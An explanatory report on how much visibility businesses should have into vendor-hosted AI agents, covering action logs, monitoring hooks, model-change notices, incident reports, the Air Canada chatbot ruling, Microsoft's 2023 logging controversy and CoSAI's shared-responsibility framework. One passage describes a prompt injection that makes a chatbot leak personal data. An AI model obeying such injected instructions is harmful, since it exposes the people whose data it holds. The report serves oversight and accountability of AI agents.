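# What businesses should be entitled to see of the third-party AI agents they deploy

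## What is a hosted AI agent, and who can see what it does?

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task in several steps, using other software to do so. It is nearly always built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which takes in text and produces text. A system that looks up a shopper's order, sends the refund and writes to the shopper without a clerk's involvement is an agent, while a chatbot that drafts a refund email for a clerk to check and send hardly counts as one. A hosted agent runs on the computers of the company that sells it (the vendor) and connects over the internet to the systems of the business that uses it (the customer).

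*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that the consulting firm McKinsey ran in May and June. Among respondents at organizations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more, 40% said their organization was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. McKinsey's definition of an agent covers both hosted agents and agents that companies run themselves, so the share using hosted agents is presumably lower.

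Because the vendor runs the agent, it holds most of the record of what the agent does. How much of that record the customer should be entitled to see is a legal, commercial and technical question. To answer it, it helps to know first what each side sees without any agreement.

### How a run unfolds

A run is one execution of an agent, from the request that triggers it to the last action. A person can start a run by typing an instruction, but some runs start automatically. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Six were business platforms on which a new email or a change in a database can start a run that proceeds without human involvement.

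Once a run is triggered, a program called the harness assembles a prompt from the agent's standing instructions, a list of available tools and the request itself. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns text that often includes a plan and usually ends in a tool call, a single request to another piece of software, such as reading a record or sending an email. The model can only produce text, so the harness carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which can then revise its plan. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), a post by the company that makes the Claude models, describes this loop as something developers once had to build themselves and vendors now sell as a service.

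Take a retailer that uses a vendor's agent to handle refunds. A shopper writes to say that a $60 kettle arrived cracked.

1. The shopper's email reaches the retailer's support inbox and triggers a run.
2. The harness sends the email and the retailer's instructions to the model, which returns a short plan and a first tool call.
3. The agent reads the shopper's record in the retailer's database. The shopper bought the kettle twelve days ago and has never asked for a refund before.
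4. The agent consults the refund policy, a document that the retailer uploaded to the vendor's platform. The policy allows refunds on damaged goods within 30 days.
5. The agent issues a $60 payment through the retailer's account with a payment processor.
6. The agent sends the shopper a confirmation through the retailer's mail system, and the run ends.

In the simplest design, this takes four tool calls and five calls to the model, one before each tool call and one to finish. The whole process might take less than a minute.

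### The parties, and a word to be careful with

The retailer is the customer here. The vendor sells and runs the agent. The model developer trained the model inside it, and is often a different company. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents they indexed relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and only the big AI companies and Chinese developers ran models of their own. A cloud host, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), may supply the computers that run the agent or the model. The owners of the connected tools include the retailer, which owns the database and the mail system, and the payment processor.

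Writing on this subject often uses the word "deployer", but not always for the same party. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the deployer is whoever operates an AI system and serves it to users, which is the vendor. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, uses the word for the customer. *Article 3* (European Commission) defines the deployer as the body "using an AI system under its authority", which is the retailer, while the vendor will normally be a "provider". Staufer and colleagues also use "deployer" for the business customer, although their paper shares two authors with Chan's. Yesiltuna (2026) traces the term through the Act's drafting and notes that it replaced "user" in an earlier text and was almost new to EU law. The words "customer" and "vendor" avoid this ambiguity.

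### What each party sees by default

Chan and colleagues give the general rule that whoever runs an agent can see all of its inputs and outputs, while the owner of a tool sees only the traffic to that tool. The table applies this rule to the refund, assuming that the vendor has given the retailer no log or dashboard and sends its model calls directly to the model's developer.

| Step | Customer (retailer) | Vendor | Model developer | Payment processor |
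|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email triggers the run | The email | The email and the start of the run | Nothing yet | Nothing |
| Model returns a plan | Nothing | Full prompt, plan, model version | Prompt and plan | Nothing |
| Agent reads the record | A read in its database log | The call and the record | The record, inside the next prompt | Nothing |
| Agent consults the policy | Nothing | The call and the policy text | The policy text, inside the next prompt | Nothing |
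| Agent issues the payment | The payment on its account | The call and the confirmation | The same, as text | The payment request |
| Agent sends the email | The sent message | The call and the message | The same, as text | Nothing |

The retailer can find a database read, a payment and an email in its own systems, but nothing there links them as one run or gives a reason for them. It has no record of the policy step, because the agent consulted a copy held by the vendor. If the payment turned out to be wrong, the retailer could not tell from its own records whether the agent had misapplied the policy, retrieved an outdated version or never opened the document.

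Even existing records of an agent's actions can leave out who requested them. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) describes agents that staff can call on from Slack, a workplace messaging service. Slack cannot pause a run while each person logs in to the connected apps, so these agents generally work through shared accounts. A retailer's database would presumably record a read by the shared account, and the retailer would have to look elsewhere for the name of the employee who asked for it.

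The model developer sees only what goes into the model and what comes out, but that includes the shopper's record and the payment confirmation, because the harness feeds every tool result back into the model. How long the developer keeps this text varies. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives 30 days as the default limit for text that businesses send directly to its models, and some businesses have negotiated zero retention. Anthropic withdrew that option in most cases for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since June 9, 2026, requires prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days on every platform. Anthropic states that none of its staff can read the retained text by default, but that a small group of approved reviewers can open it through a controlled route, for instance after an automated system has flagged it.

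If the vendor reaches the model through a cloud host, the host can take the developer's place in the table. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the developers of the models on its Bedrock service do not receive customers' prompts or outputs. AWS keeps this text for up to 30 days when a customer uses Anthropic's newest Claude Fable models. AWS staff may review it, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. AWS does not keep any prompts or outputs for many other models.

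The vendor's column lists what the vendor can record, which may be more than it does record. Chan and colleagues point out that a company running an agent may choose not to collect or store the inputs, out of respect for users' privacy. The vendor also does not see the shopper's angry reply the next morning, or know that the database had the wrong purchase date. Staufer and colleagues note that HubSpot, a business software company, cannot foresee every use that a business will make of its Breeze agents, and that the business cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

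### Three hosting arrangements

The table describes a finished product, such as HubSpot's Breeze, in which the vendor runs everything and the customer mostly fills in settings. HubSpot selects the model automatically and, as of the end of 2025, supported only OpenAI's models, so a retailer using Breeze depended on a model developer it had not chosen. OpenAI's workspace agents are also a finished product, but the vendor and the model developer are the same company. They run in OpenAI's cloud, on request or on a schedule, and need human approval before changing anything in another system unless whoever set up the agent has decided otherwise. Customers on OpenAI's Enterprise and Edu plans can export records of each run, including the agent's messages and its calls to connected apps. Those exports fill in much of the customer's column in the table, but OpenAI decides what they include.

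A customer can instead build its own agent on a vendor's platform. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a service in which the customer chooses the model, writes the instructions and connects the tools, while Anthropic runs the loop. The customer therefore knows things that a finished product might conceal, such as which model the agent uses and what its instructions are. Anthropic stores the history of events in each run, and the customer can fetch all of it. The customer can also move the sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which the agent runs code and edits files, onto its own machines. This gives the customer a closer view of what the agent does to files and networks, but Anthropic still runs the loop and stores the history.

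Platforms also add another company between a business and the agent's host. Notion, which makes workplace software, runs its Custom Agents on Anthropic's service. As Anthropic's customer, Notion can fetch the event history, but a business that assigns work to a Notion agent sees only what Notion passes on. Outsourcing can limit what a business sees in a similar way. *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), a briefing from the international law firm Mayer Brown, describes businesses that hand a whole process to a service provider, which then uses agents in its own operations. A retailer that outsourced its refunds this way might see the refunds but no record of what the agents did.

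In the third arrangement, the customer hosts the agent. It runs the harness on its own computers or rented cloud machines, so it has the record of each run from the start. Anthropic sells a toolkit for this, which can send its records to whatever monitoring software the customer already uses, and also offers a version of the whole Managed Agents service for customers to run themselves. The customer takes over most of what is in the vendor's column. The model developer's column stays the same as long as the agent calls an outside model, because the prompts still leave the customer's systems and the developer still decides when to alter or retire the model. A customer avoids this only by downloading an openly released model and running it on its own machines. It then has no vendor to ask for anything, so self-hosting mostly serves as a point of comparison for hosted agents.

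### What customers might be entitled to, and in what sense

Four kinds of visibility are in dispute.

An action log is a time-stamped record of what an agent did in a run, including its tool calls and their results. For the cracked kettle, it would list the database read, the policy lookup, the payment and the email in order. Vendors differ widely in what they provide. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents they studied provided detailed traces of their actions, while 12 offered no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user hit a limit. For many of the business agents, they could not tell whether customers could monitor individual runs. They worked mainly from public documents and stopped at the end of 2025, so some products have probably improved since. OpenAI's April 2026 overview, for example, describes traces of every run.

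A monitoring hook is a connection point through which the customer's software can monitor an action as it happens and approve, block or halt it. The retailer might use one to hold any refund above $50 until a clerk approves it, so the kettle refund would wait. Hooks and logs can each exist without the other. Chan and colleagues compare real-time monitoring to a filter that deletes abusive messages in a chat service, which can work without anyone keeping a copy of the chat.

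A model change notice is a message from the vendor that the model, its settings or its safeguards will change or have changed. If the vendor replaces the model on Monday night, a different model handles Tuesday's refunds, but the retailer's database and payment records look the same as before.

In an incident report, a vendor tells its customers about a failure, breach or harmful act involving the agent or its model. Suppose someone uses forged emails to get refunds from another retailer's copy of the same agent. The first retailer's logs of its own runs, however complete, would contain no sign of this.

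"Entitled" is also ambiguous, and people who argue about these four things often use the word differently. In the weakest sense, a customer is entitled to information because the vendor offers it. A retailer that reads its refund log on a vendor's dashboard is entitled in this sense, but may have no assurance that the dashboard will exist next year. A customer can also be entitled because the vendor has promised the information by contract. Mayer Brown advises companies that hire an integrator, a firm that assembles agents for them, to secure access to logs, tool-use records, prompts and model versions, but a company has no contractual right to these until the other side signs. A law may also require disclosure, whatever the contract provides. Finally, someone may argue that vendors owe customers the information even where no product, contract or law provides it, which is a claim about what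 the rules should be.

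## Why might a customer be owed more than the vendor chooses to show?

A retailer whose refund agent makes a mistake would like to see the record of it, but that alone does not oblige the vendor to share it. Where no contract or law settles the matter, an argument that the vendor owes more has to apply between two businesses that were both free to refuse the deal. The main possible reasons are the customer's responsibility for what the agent does, the difficulty of judging an agent from outside, and the interests of people who never agreed to deal with it.

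### Answering for an agent's acts

The argument from responsibility is that the customer answers to other people for what the agent does, and that it is unfair to make anyone answer for conduct they cannot oversee. The vendor of a hosted agent holds most of the means of oversight, so on this argument the vendor should share them.

A small-claims ruling in British Columbia, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), supports the first premise. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, a passenger who had already traveled could still claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy, on a page linked in the chatbot's answer, did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, and the airline refused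 the refund, arguing that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", found the airline responsible for all the information on its website and awarded C$650.88 in damages.

The ruling is a limited precedent for agents. As Business Law Today points out, it is not a court decision. The chatbot gave information but took no action. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about the nature of its chatbot, and the decision does not mention who built it, so Rivers never considered what an outside vendor might owe. Better logs would have done little to help the airline. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, and three days after receiving it an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading. The airline could presumably have caught the error earlier by asking the chatbot a few questions.

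Rivers ruled against Air Canada because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate. How much care a business can take depends on what it can see of the agent. A retailer can test a chatbot by asking it questions, but it cannot tell from its payment records whether a refund agent read the current policy.

According to the law firm Clifford Chance's briefing *Agentic AI* (2026), under many technology contracts the supplier largely controls whether the agent behaves properly, within the permissions that the customer sets, "yet the customer absorbs the compliance consequences" if the agent breaks the law. Most such contracts cap the supplier's liability at the fees paid and exclude the losses that a faulty agent is most likely to cause, such as lost profits from a mispriced product. In *Spotlight on agentic AI liability*, the law firm Bristows also expects broad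 exclusions for an agent's mistakes. Clifford Chance adds that a customer without explicit rights may be unable to read the logs, suspend the agent or get the supplier's help with an investigation. The firm sells advice on these contracts and does not count how many contain such terms, so its account is best treated as expert opinion.

Even if both premises hold, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a contract could instead make the vendor liable, which would give it a strong reason to watch its own agent. The customer could also require its clerks to handle large refunds, in line with Clifford Chance's advice to limit an agent's authority. But if a regulator asks why the agent kept refusing refunds to one group of shoppers, an indemnity (the vendor's promise to cover the customer's losses) would not help the customer explain. The argument from responsibility is therefore much stronger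 where the customer has to explain or correct a decision than where it only stands to lose money.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) gives a reason to doubt that access alone would be enough. Kolt draws on the economics of principal-agent problems, which arise when someone delegates work to a party who knows more about how the work is going. The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that these might fail with AI agents, which make decisions that people cannot interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale. A retailer whose agent handles 5,000 refunds a day could not supervise it as it would a clerk, even with every log. Kolt still wants visibility, as part of new technical and legal infrastructure that also deals with liability. But a retailer that uses a hosted agent also delegates to the company that runs the software. Incentives and enforcement do work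 on companies, and records of what the agent did would help the retailer apply them.

### Quality that the buyer cannot see

Suppose two vendors sell refund agents. One spends an extra 10 cents per run on checking that the agent has the current policy, which cuts wrongful $60 payments from 2% of runs to 1%. The check saves the retailer an average of 60 cents per run, so the retailer would be willing to pay for it. But a retailer that cannot tell the agents apart will pay the same for both, so the careful vendor earns 10 cents less per run and will probably drop the check. The economist George Akerlof made the general argument in 1970, using the market for used cars.

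The argument fails where buyers can learn about quality in other ways, as they often can. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, note that competition already pushes companies that host models to minimize downtime, through contracts that promise a level of service. Every customer notices an outage. A retailer will also hear from shoppers whom the agent wrongly refuses, but is much less likely to hear from those who received money they weren't due. Under-investment is therefore likely to be worst for errors that please the person dealing with the agent or take months to surface. Trials, warranties and outside audits could reveal some of these, so anyone who relies on this argument needs to name a failure that customers would pay to avoid and that such methods miss.

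### How much vendors disclose now

The agent index by Staufer and colleagues gives some idea of what a buyer can find out before signing. So does *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores the public disclosures of the companies that train the underlying models.

| | Staufer and colleagues | Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 30 agents, including 13 business platforms | 13 companies, each judged on a flagship model |
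| Date | Public information up to December 31, 2025 | Flagship models as of May 2025 |
| Method | 45 fields per agent; no testing of the agents | 100 indicators; two scorers worked independently, and companies could respond |
| Overall result | No public information for 135 of 240 safety fields | Mean score of 40.69 out of 100 |
| Spread | Safety fields left empty: 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents, 44% for chat agents | From 14 (xAI and Midjourney) to 95 (IBM) |

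The business platforms, which matter most to a company choosing a hosted agent, had the largest share of empty safety fields. Staufer and colleagues found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents. HubSpot had an outside firm try to break into its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results. An empty field means only that the researchers found nothing. They asked the companies to correct their entries and received substantive comments on only four agents.

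The mean score for model developers was 58 in 2024, but the apparent fall since then is hard to interpret and less well established than the low level of disclosure. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, left only nine unchanged and made several others stricter. Seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14, and those that do tend to score higher. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, also lists a decline in transparency for 2025.

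Many of the indicators, such as the energy used in training, matter little to a retailer, but some do matter. All 13 companies published a change log for their models, but six, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, did not disclose how they number and retire versions, which can make it hard for a business to be sure it is using the right one. Twelve companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability scores help to sell a model, while reporting risks could invite lawsuits. This is roughly what one would expect from the argument about hidden quality.

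However, business buyers may already be getting more information than the public does, since the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses. Amazon, which the index also groups with companies that sell mainly to businesses, scored 39, slightly below the mean. Buyers also learn little about an agent from openness about the model it is built on. IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history, yet Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop IBM's watsonx agent while it works.

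Both indexes measure what the public can see, but a paying customer may see more after logging in. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) recommends that companies consider who a disclosure is for and which decisions it might inform. A retailer comparing refund agents would probably learn more from a sample log and an error rate than from either index.

### Harm to people outside the deal

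The refund agent might email one shopper's address and purchase history to another. The first shopper has no contract with the vendor and no way to see what happened. Moffatt had a screenshot because the chatbot made its mistake in a conversation. When an agent leaks a record or rejects a job application in the background, the injured person has nothing to save. No one can trace the harm unless someone keeps a record, and the vendor and the customer may have little reason to pay for one when someone else bears the loss.

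Chan and colleagues propose agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier would mark an agent's outputs, such as a request to a payment processor, and could link to a card listing the underlying system, the tools the agent can use and the people and companies behind it. Activity logs would help investigators reconstruct an incident and connect it to particular choices by the user. In one of their examples, a regulator hears of an agent running financial scams, matches the identifier on the transactions to the agent's card and asks the company that runs the agent to investigate or shut it down.

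The vendor and the owners of connected tools would hold these logs. Regulators, investigators and researchers could each see the minimum they need for a legitimate purpose. Some might see only summary statistics, while others who show a compelling need could obtain records that identify individual users. The customer appears mostly as a user whom the records might expose or whose secrets need protection. Stein and colleagues likewise want governments to collect data on how people use AI and link it to incident reports. Chan and colleagues don't recommend adopting their measures immediately, and call for more work on limiting the harm these could do.

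The interests of outsiders thus justify keeping records and letting a neutral party read them, but they don't by themselves justify giving the records to the customer. The reason to do that is that the injured shopper will complain to the retailer, not to a vendor the shopper has never heard of, and the retailer can usually fix the problem fastest. But the retailer may itself be at fault. If it told the agent to stall valid claims, it would have a motive to get rid of the log. Outsiders therefore need a copy that the customer cannot alter or delete, whatever else the customer receives.

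### The case for leaving it to the parties

The opposing view is that businesses can decide for themselves which records are worth paying for. A retailer that values logs at $200 a month can look for a vendor that will supply them for less. If it finds none, the logs probably cost more to supply than they are worth to the retailer, and a law requiring them would force it to buy something it had decided against. Customers also have different needs. A bank might need a record of every tool call, while a florist might accept an occasional wrong refund in exchange for a cheaper agent.

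Bargaining seems to work for some customers. Clifford Chance thinks customers who pay substantial sums or have a wider relationship with the supplier are likely to get better terms. It also expects suppliers to improve their commitments as adoption grows, as they did when businesses began to rent software online. Model developers' scores vary widely, and Wan and colleagues attribute this largely to the companies' own choices. This suggests that vendors have room to compete on openness.

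Mandates also cost money, and much of the cost may not depend on a vendor's size. If a compliant logging system costs $500,000 a year to maintain, a vendor with 10,000 customers needs $50 from each, and a vendor with 100 customers needs $5,000. Some small vendors might leave the market, leaving customers fewer choices. Chan and colleagues see a related danger in their own proposals. If useful tools accept only agents from certified vendors, users may have to buy from a few vendors that serve them badly. They suggest exploring voluntary standards first. Opponents of a mandate still need real cost figures, because a vendor that already keeps detailed logs to fix its own product might be able to share them cheaply.

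More information can also hurt the customer. Suppose a vendor sends the retailer 40,000 logs a month and the retailer reads 200. If the agent has been refusing valid claims, a shopper's lawyer could point out that the retailer had the evidence for weeks. Under a test of reasonable care, the retailer might be worse off than if it had never received the logs. Technology's Legal Edge, a blog on technology law, notes that making the customer responsible for oversight raises questions about the supplier's liability for errors, especially since customers can only perform spot-checks. This is a stronger objection to a duty to review every log than to a right to see them. A contract or law could grant access and specify that receiving a log does not relieve the vendor of liability.

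The objection also raises a problem for the bargaining view, because if clear records expose both the vendor and the customer to claims, the two may agree to keep none, and the shoppers would be worse off.

### When bargaining is likely to fail

Anyone who would leave visibility to contract has to show that ordinary customers can find, compare and afford an agent that lets them see what they need. A supporter of a mandate has to show that customers cannot do this, or that the harm falls on people outside the contract. The supporter also has to show that the required record would lead someone to act differently, for example by stopping a run or correcting a refund.

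Liability can make customers and vendors take some of the harm to outsiders into account when they negotiate. A company that has to pay for its chatbot's errors, as Air Canada did, has a reason to demand better oversight from the vendor. But this works only when injured people notice the error, can prove it and think it worth pursuing. Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada took about 15 months and ended in an award of a few hundred dollars.

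Small buyers have little leverage. Clifford Chance accepts that negotiating may not be an option for off-the-shelf tools, and a florist who pays $100 a month for an agent could easily spend more on a lawyer than on a year of the service. Small buyers can sometimes benefit from what large ones obtain, because a vendor that builds a log viewer for a bank can offer it to everyone at little extra cost. But the vendor can instead reserve the viewer for certain plans, as OpenAI does with its exports of run records.

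A retailer can choose among many agent vendors, and nine of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied let the customer pick from several companies' models. Competition among vendors could plausibly improve action logs, because vendors produce those themselves. It is less likely to produce early notice of model changes or reports of incidents involving the model, because those depend on the model developer. A few developers supply most of the agents, so a retailer that changes vendors may well end up with the same developer.

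## What does the cloud's division of responsibility suggest for agents?

Cloud computing raised a similar question years before agents, because a business that rents computers also depends on someone else to run and record much of its work. Cloud providers answer part of it by publishing a shared-responsibility model, which divides security duties between provider and customer. Broadly, the provider secures the service, and the customer secures what it puts on the service.

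How responsibility is divided between provider and customer depends on the type of service. Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* starts with a company that has its own data center and is responsible for everything. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the company rents computing power, and the provider maintains the building and the hardware while the company maintains the operating system and its own programs. With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider also maintains the operating system and the tools for building applications. With software as a service (SaaS), such as web-based email, the provider runs the whole program, and the customer looks after its data, accounts and settings. Hosted agents roughly fit this scheme. HubSpot's Breeze is a kind of SaaS, while an agent that a retailer builds on Anthropic's service is closer to PaaS. A retailer that runs its own agent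 on rented machines is using IaaS.

The software reseller SoftwareOne (2026) thinks the cloud model works because customers know their duties and have built the capacity to carry them out. But dividing duties doesn't determine what customers can see of the provider's share. That became a public issue in 2023, after an attack on Microsoft's email service.

### The log that cost extra

In May 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China began reading Exchange Online customers' email. According to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, the group had obtained a signing key, which Microsoft uses to certify that a user has logged in. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made it work for business accounts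 too. The group accessed the mail of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Protecting the key and fixing the flaw were Microsoft's job under any version of the shared-responsibility model, but a customer, the State Department, noticed the break-in first. Its security staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that looked for unusual patterns in a log of every access to a mailbox. The alert went off on June 16, and the department called Microsoft. The staff could write the alert only because the department had bought a more expensive license that included the log. Customers on the standard license could not see the log, and few if any of the other victims had paid for the more expensive one.

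The Commerce Department did not have the license for Microsoft's premium logging service. Microsoft told the department on June 23 that hackers had taken its data two days earlier, but later records put the first access at June 6. When Commerce asked for the logs, Microsoft switched on the premium service and shared part of what it had. It could not supply the full history because it had not collected those records for customers without the license. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had the same trouble checking what Microsoft said about earlier activity in British accounts. A right to see logs is of little use after an incident if the vendor starts recording only when the customer asks.

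The Board wrote that charging extra for detailed security logs "should stop." It recommended that providers log every access to a customer's business data, including access by their own staff, let the customer read these logs at no extra charge, and keep them for at least six months. The Board also recommended linking all the credentials that stem from one login, because the logs customers received did not show how the hackers' credentials were related. The retailer has a similar problem connecting the steps of the kettle refund.

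Some of the missing records were ones no customer would have held. Microsoft could not work out how the group got the key, partly because it had no logs of the theft. The Board therefore asked providers to log all access to such keys and keep the records for at least two years after a key expires. It also asked them to correct mistakes promptly. Microsoft had published a probable explanation of the theft in September 2023 and soon realized it had no evidence for a central part of it, but did not correct it until March 2024.

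Microsoft changed its logging policy before the Board reported. In *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, published about a month after the State Department's alert, Microsoft promised standard customers the mailbox log and more than 30 other types of log at no extra cost. It also doubled the standard retention period to 180 days. Premium customers kept some advantages, including longer retention. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had been working with Microsoft on this for over a year, and holds that all technology providers should supply good audit logs without charging for them. Neither CISA's guidance nor the Board's recommendations gave customers a legal right to the logs, so standard customers became entitled to them only in the weakest sense, because Microsoft now offers them.

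Free logs still cost money to use. Microsoft warned customers that the change could increase the data flowing into their security software by up to ten times. The Board heard that few organizations analyzed the mailbox log in detail. The State Department's alert drew on three years of experience and had raised false alarms before. CISA (2025) published a step-by-step guide to the new logs about 18 months after Microsoft announced them.

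A florist would probably never read such a log. But the State Department's alert led Microsoft to 21 other affected organizations, which benefited from the log even though most of them could not see it. If an agent vendor gives every customer logs by default, a few skilled customers may catch faults that affect the rest. This seems to require only that someone reads the logs and reports the faults, and that the vendor acts on those reports.

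### CoSAI's five layers

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project in which technology companies jointly draft security guidance, has tried to extend the cloud model to AI. In an article introducing the work, CoSAI (2026) argues that a split between provider and customer is too simple for a system that may involve a model developer, a cloud platform, an agent platform and an application builder, each of which can blame another when something goes wrong.

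CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), dated May 26, is built on the rule that each activity should have exactly one accountable party. Others may do some of the work, but one party answers for it. CoSAI sorts the activities into five layers and shows how the customer's part changes with the type of service:

| Layer | What it covers | Finished product (SaaS) | AI platform (PaaS) | Agent platform | Rented infrastructure (IaaS) |
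|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Policies, staff training, legal compliance | Shared | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Information | Data the system uses, and who governs it | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer |
| Application | The agent's design, safety systems and tool connections | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer |
| Platform | The service that runs the model | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer |
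| Model provider | Training, testing and documenting the model | None | Evaluating the model | Shared | Customer |

"Shared" means each side has its own defined duties. For a finished product, the customer sets the business rules and classifies its data, while the vendor designs the agent and its safety systems. The matrix also has a provider row in each layer, but every cell in those rows is marked "provider-managed", even where the customer's cell is marked "customer-owned". CoSAI's more detailed tables are a better guide.

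CoSAI illustrates the layers with a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that the model will read. In its example, an attacker uses one to make a chatbot reveal personal data. The model developer is responsible for the model's weakness to such attacks, the cloud platform for keeping customers' systems apart, the application developer for the missing guardrails, and the business for deciding which data the chatbot could reach. The same four responsibilities would apply if the refund agent sent one shopper's address to another shopper after such an attack.

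Responsibility for the kettle refund is harder to assign. Suppose the retailer shortened its refund period from 30 days to 10 last week, and the agent still refunded a shopper who had bought the kettle twelve days earlier. CoSAI's table of prompts holds the company that built a finished product accountable for the documents the agent retrieves, which would make the vendor responsible. But CoSAI also makes the customer, here the retailer, responsible for governing its own data. So the vendor is at fault if its system kept serving the old policy after the retailer uploaded the new one, but the retailer is at fault if it forgot to upload it.

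Deciding between them requires the vendor's record of when the new policy arrived and which version the agent read. A division of accountability is therefore hard for the customer to use unless the vendor also shares some evidence.

If the retailer had built the agent on a vendor's platform, the retailer would be accountable for the agent's standing instructions and would share accountability for retrieved documents. The vendor would be accountable for the prompts that govern planning and tool calls.

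### More autonomy, more evidence

CoSAI also grades agents by how much they do without human involvement, adapting a scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. The refund examples in the table are illustrations.

| Level | The person's part | The agent's authority | A refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: No automation | Does the whole task | Gives information only | Shows a clerk the policy |
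| L1: Human-initiated | Starts each action | Takes single steps | Looks up an order when a clerk asks |
| L2: Human-approved | Approves plans | Acts after approval | Proposes a $60 refund and waits |
| L3: Human-supervised | Watches actively | Acts within guardrails | Pays refunds while a clerk watches |
| L4: Human-on-loop | Handles exceptions | Acts alone in one domain | Pays refunds and passes odd cases to a clerk |
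| L5: Full autonomy | Reviews afterward | Decides across domains | Pays refunds and drops suppliers of faulty goods |

The agent that refunded the cracked kettle was at L4. If the retailer requires a clerk to approve refunds above $50, the agent is at L2 for those refunds and at L4 for the rest.

At L0 and L1, the customer answers for the agent's actions because a person starts each one. At L2 and L3, accountability moves to the application developer, which has to build the approval step or the guardrails. At L4 and L5, the application developer shares accountability with the agent platform's supplier. The customer still answers for the agent's limits and for deciding when a person should step in.

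Shared accountability at the top two levels of CoSAI's scheme is hard to reconcile with the rule of one accountable party. This matters little when one vendor plays both roles, but if a business uses a Notion agent on Anthropic's platform, the two companies could blame each other. The scheme also conflicts with the contracts that Clifford Chance describes, which leave the customer with most of the consequences however independently the agent acts.

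CoSAI expects more evidence as an agent's autonomy increases. At L0 and L1, ordinary application logs and a list of the tools the agent may use are enough. At L2 and L3, the business should also have evidence that approvals or guardrails work, records of the agent's reasoning and of its attempts to exceed its limits, and quarterly tests of whether a person can take over. At L4 and L5, CoSAI expects comprehensive action logs, regular reviews of the agent's permissions, tests of CoSAI's five tiers of human intervention, and tests of the off switch every month or after each deployment. An L5 agent also needs continuous monitoring and, at least quarterly, simulated attacks on its decision-making.

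A retailer using a hosted agent would have to get much of this from the vendor. CoSAI gives an example of the minimum that each type of vendor should provide:

- A model developer provides a description of the model, documentation of its training data, tests for bias, results of simulated attacks and an inventory of software components.
- A cloud or platform company provides an outside auditor's report on its security controls (a SOC 2 Type II report), a summary of attempts to break in, and commitments on handling incidents.
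- An agent provider provides documentation of the agent's behavior and of its override mechanism, plus a SOC 2 Type II report.
- A company selling a finished AI product provides whatever in these lists applies to its product.

None of them includes action logs. The retailer with an L4 agent should have comprehensive logs, but its vendor could meet the example minimum without providing any. CoSAI expects the records to exist, since it lists what an agent's telemetry (the data a system reports about its own operation) should cover, from tool calls to human overrides. But it doesn't include those records in the minimum that vendors must provide. A SOC 2 report might assure the retailer that the vendor controls access to its servers, but it would not show which refund policy the agent read on a given day.

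The framework is voluntary, so any entitlement it creates is only a published argument about what vendors should provide. CoSAI leaves penalties, liability and remedies to law and contract, and advises customers to address them in their agreements. It warns buyers that finished products carry the risk of "limited visibility into model behavior and training data", but does not oblige vendors to change anything. The named reviewers include staff of Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Dell and Cisco. Their involvement makes it more likely that vendors would accept the framework. It may also help explain why the framework's minimum requires so little of vendors, although CoSAI states that the document does not necessarily represent its members' views.

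### How Anthropic and Microsoft divide the work

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent as four components: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment it runs in. Anthropic calls each one a potential point of oversight. It also warns that a well-trained model can still go wrong because of a badly configured harness, a tool with too many permissions or an exposed environment. It advises customers to think carefully about the tools, data and permissions they give an agent.

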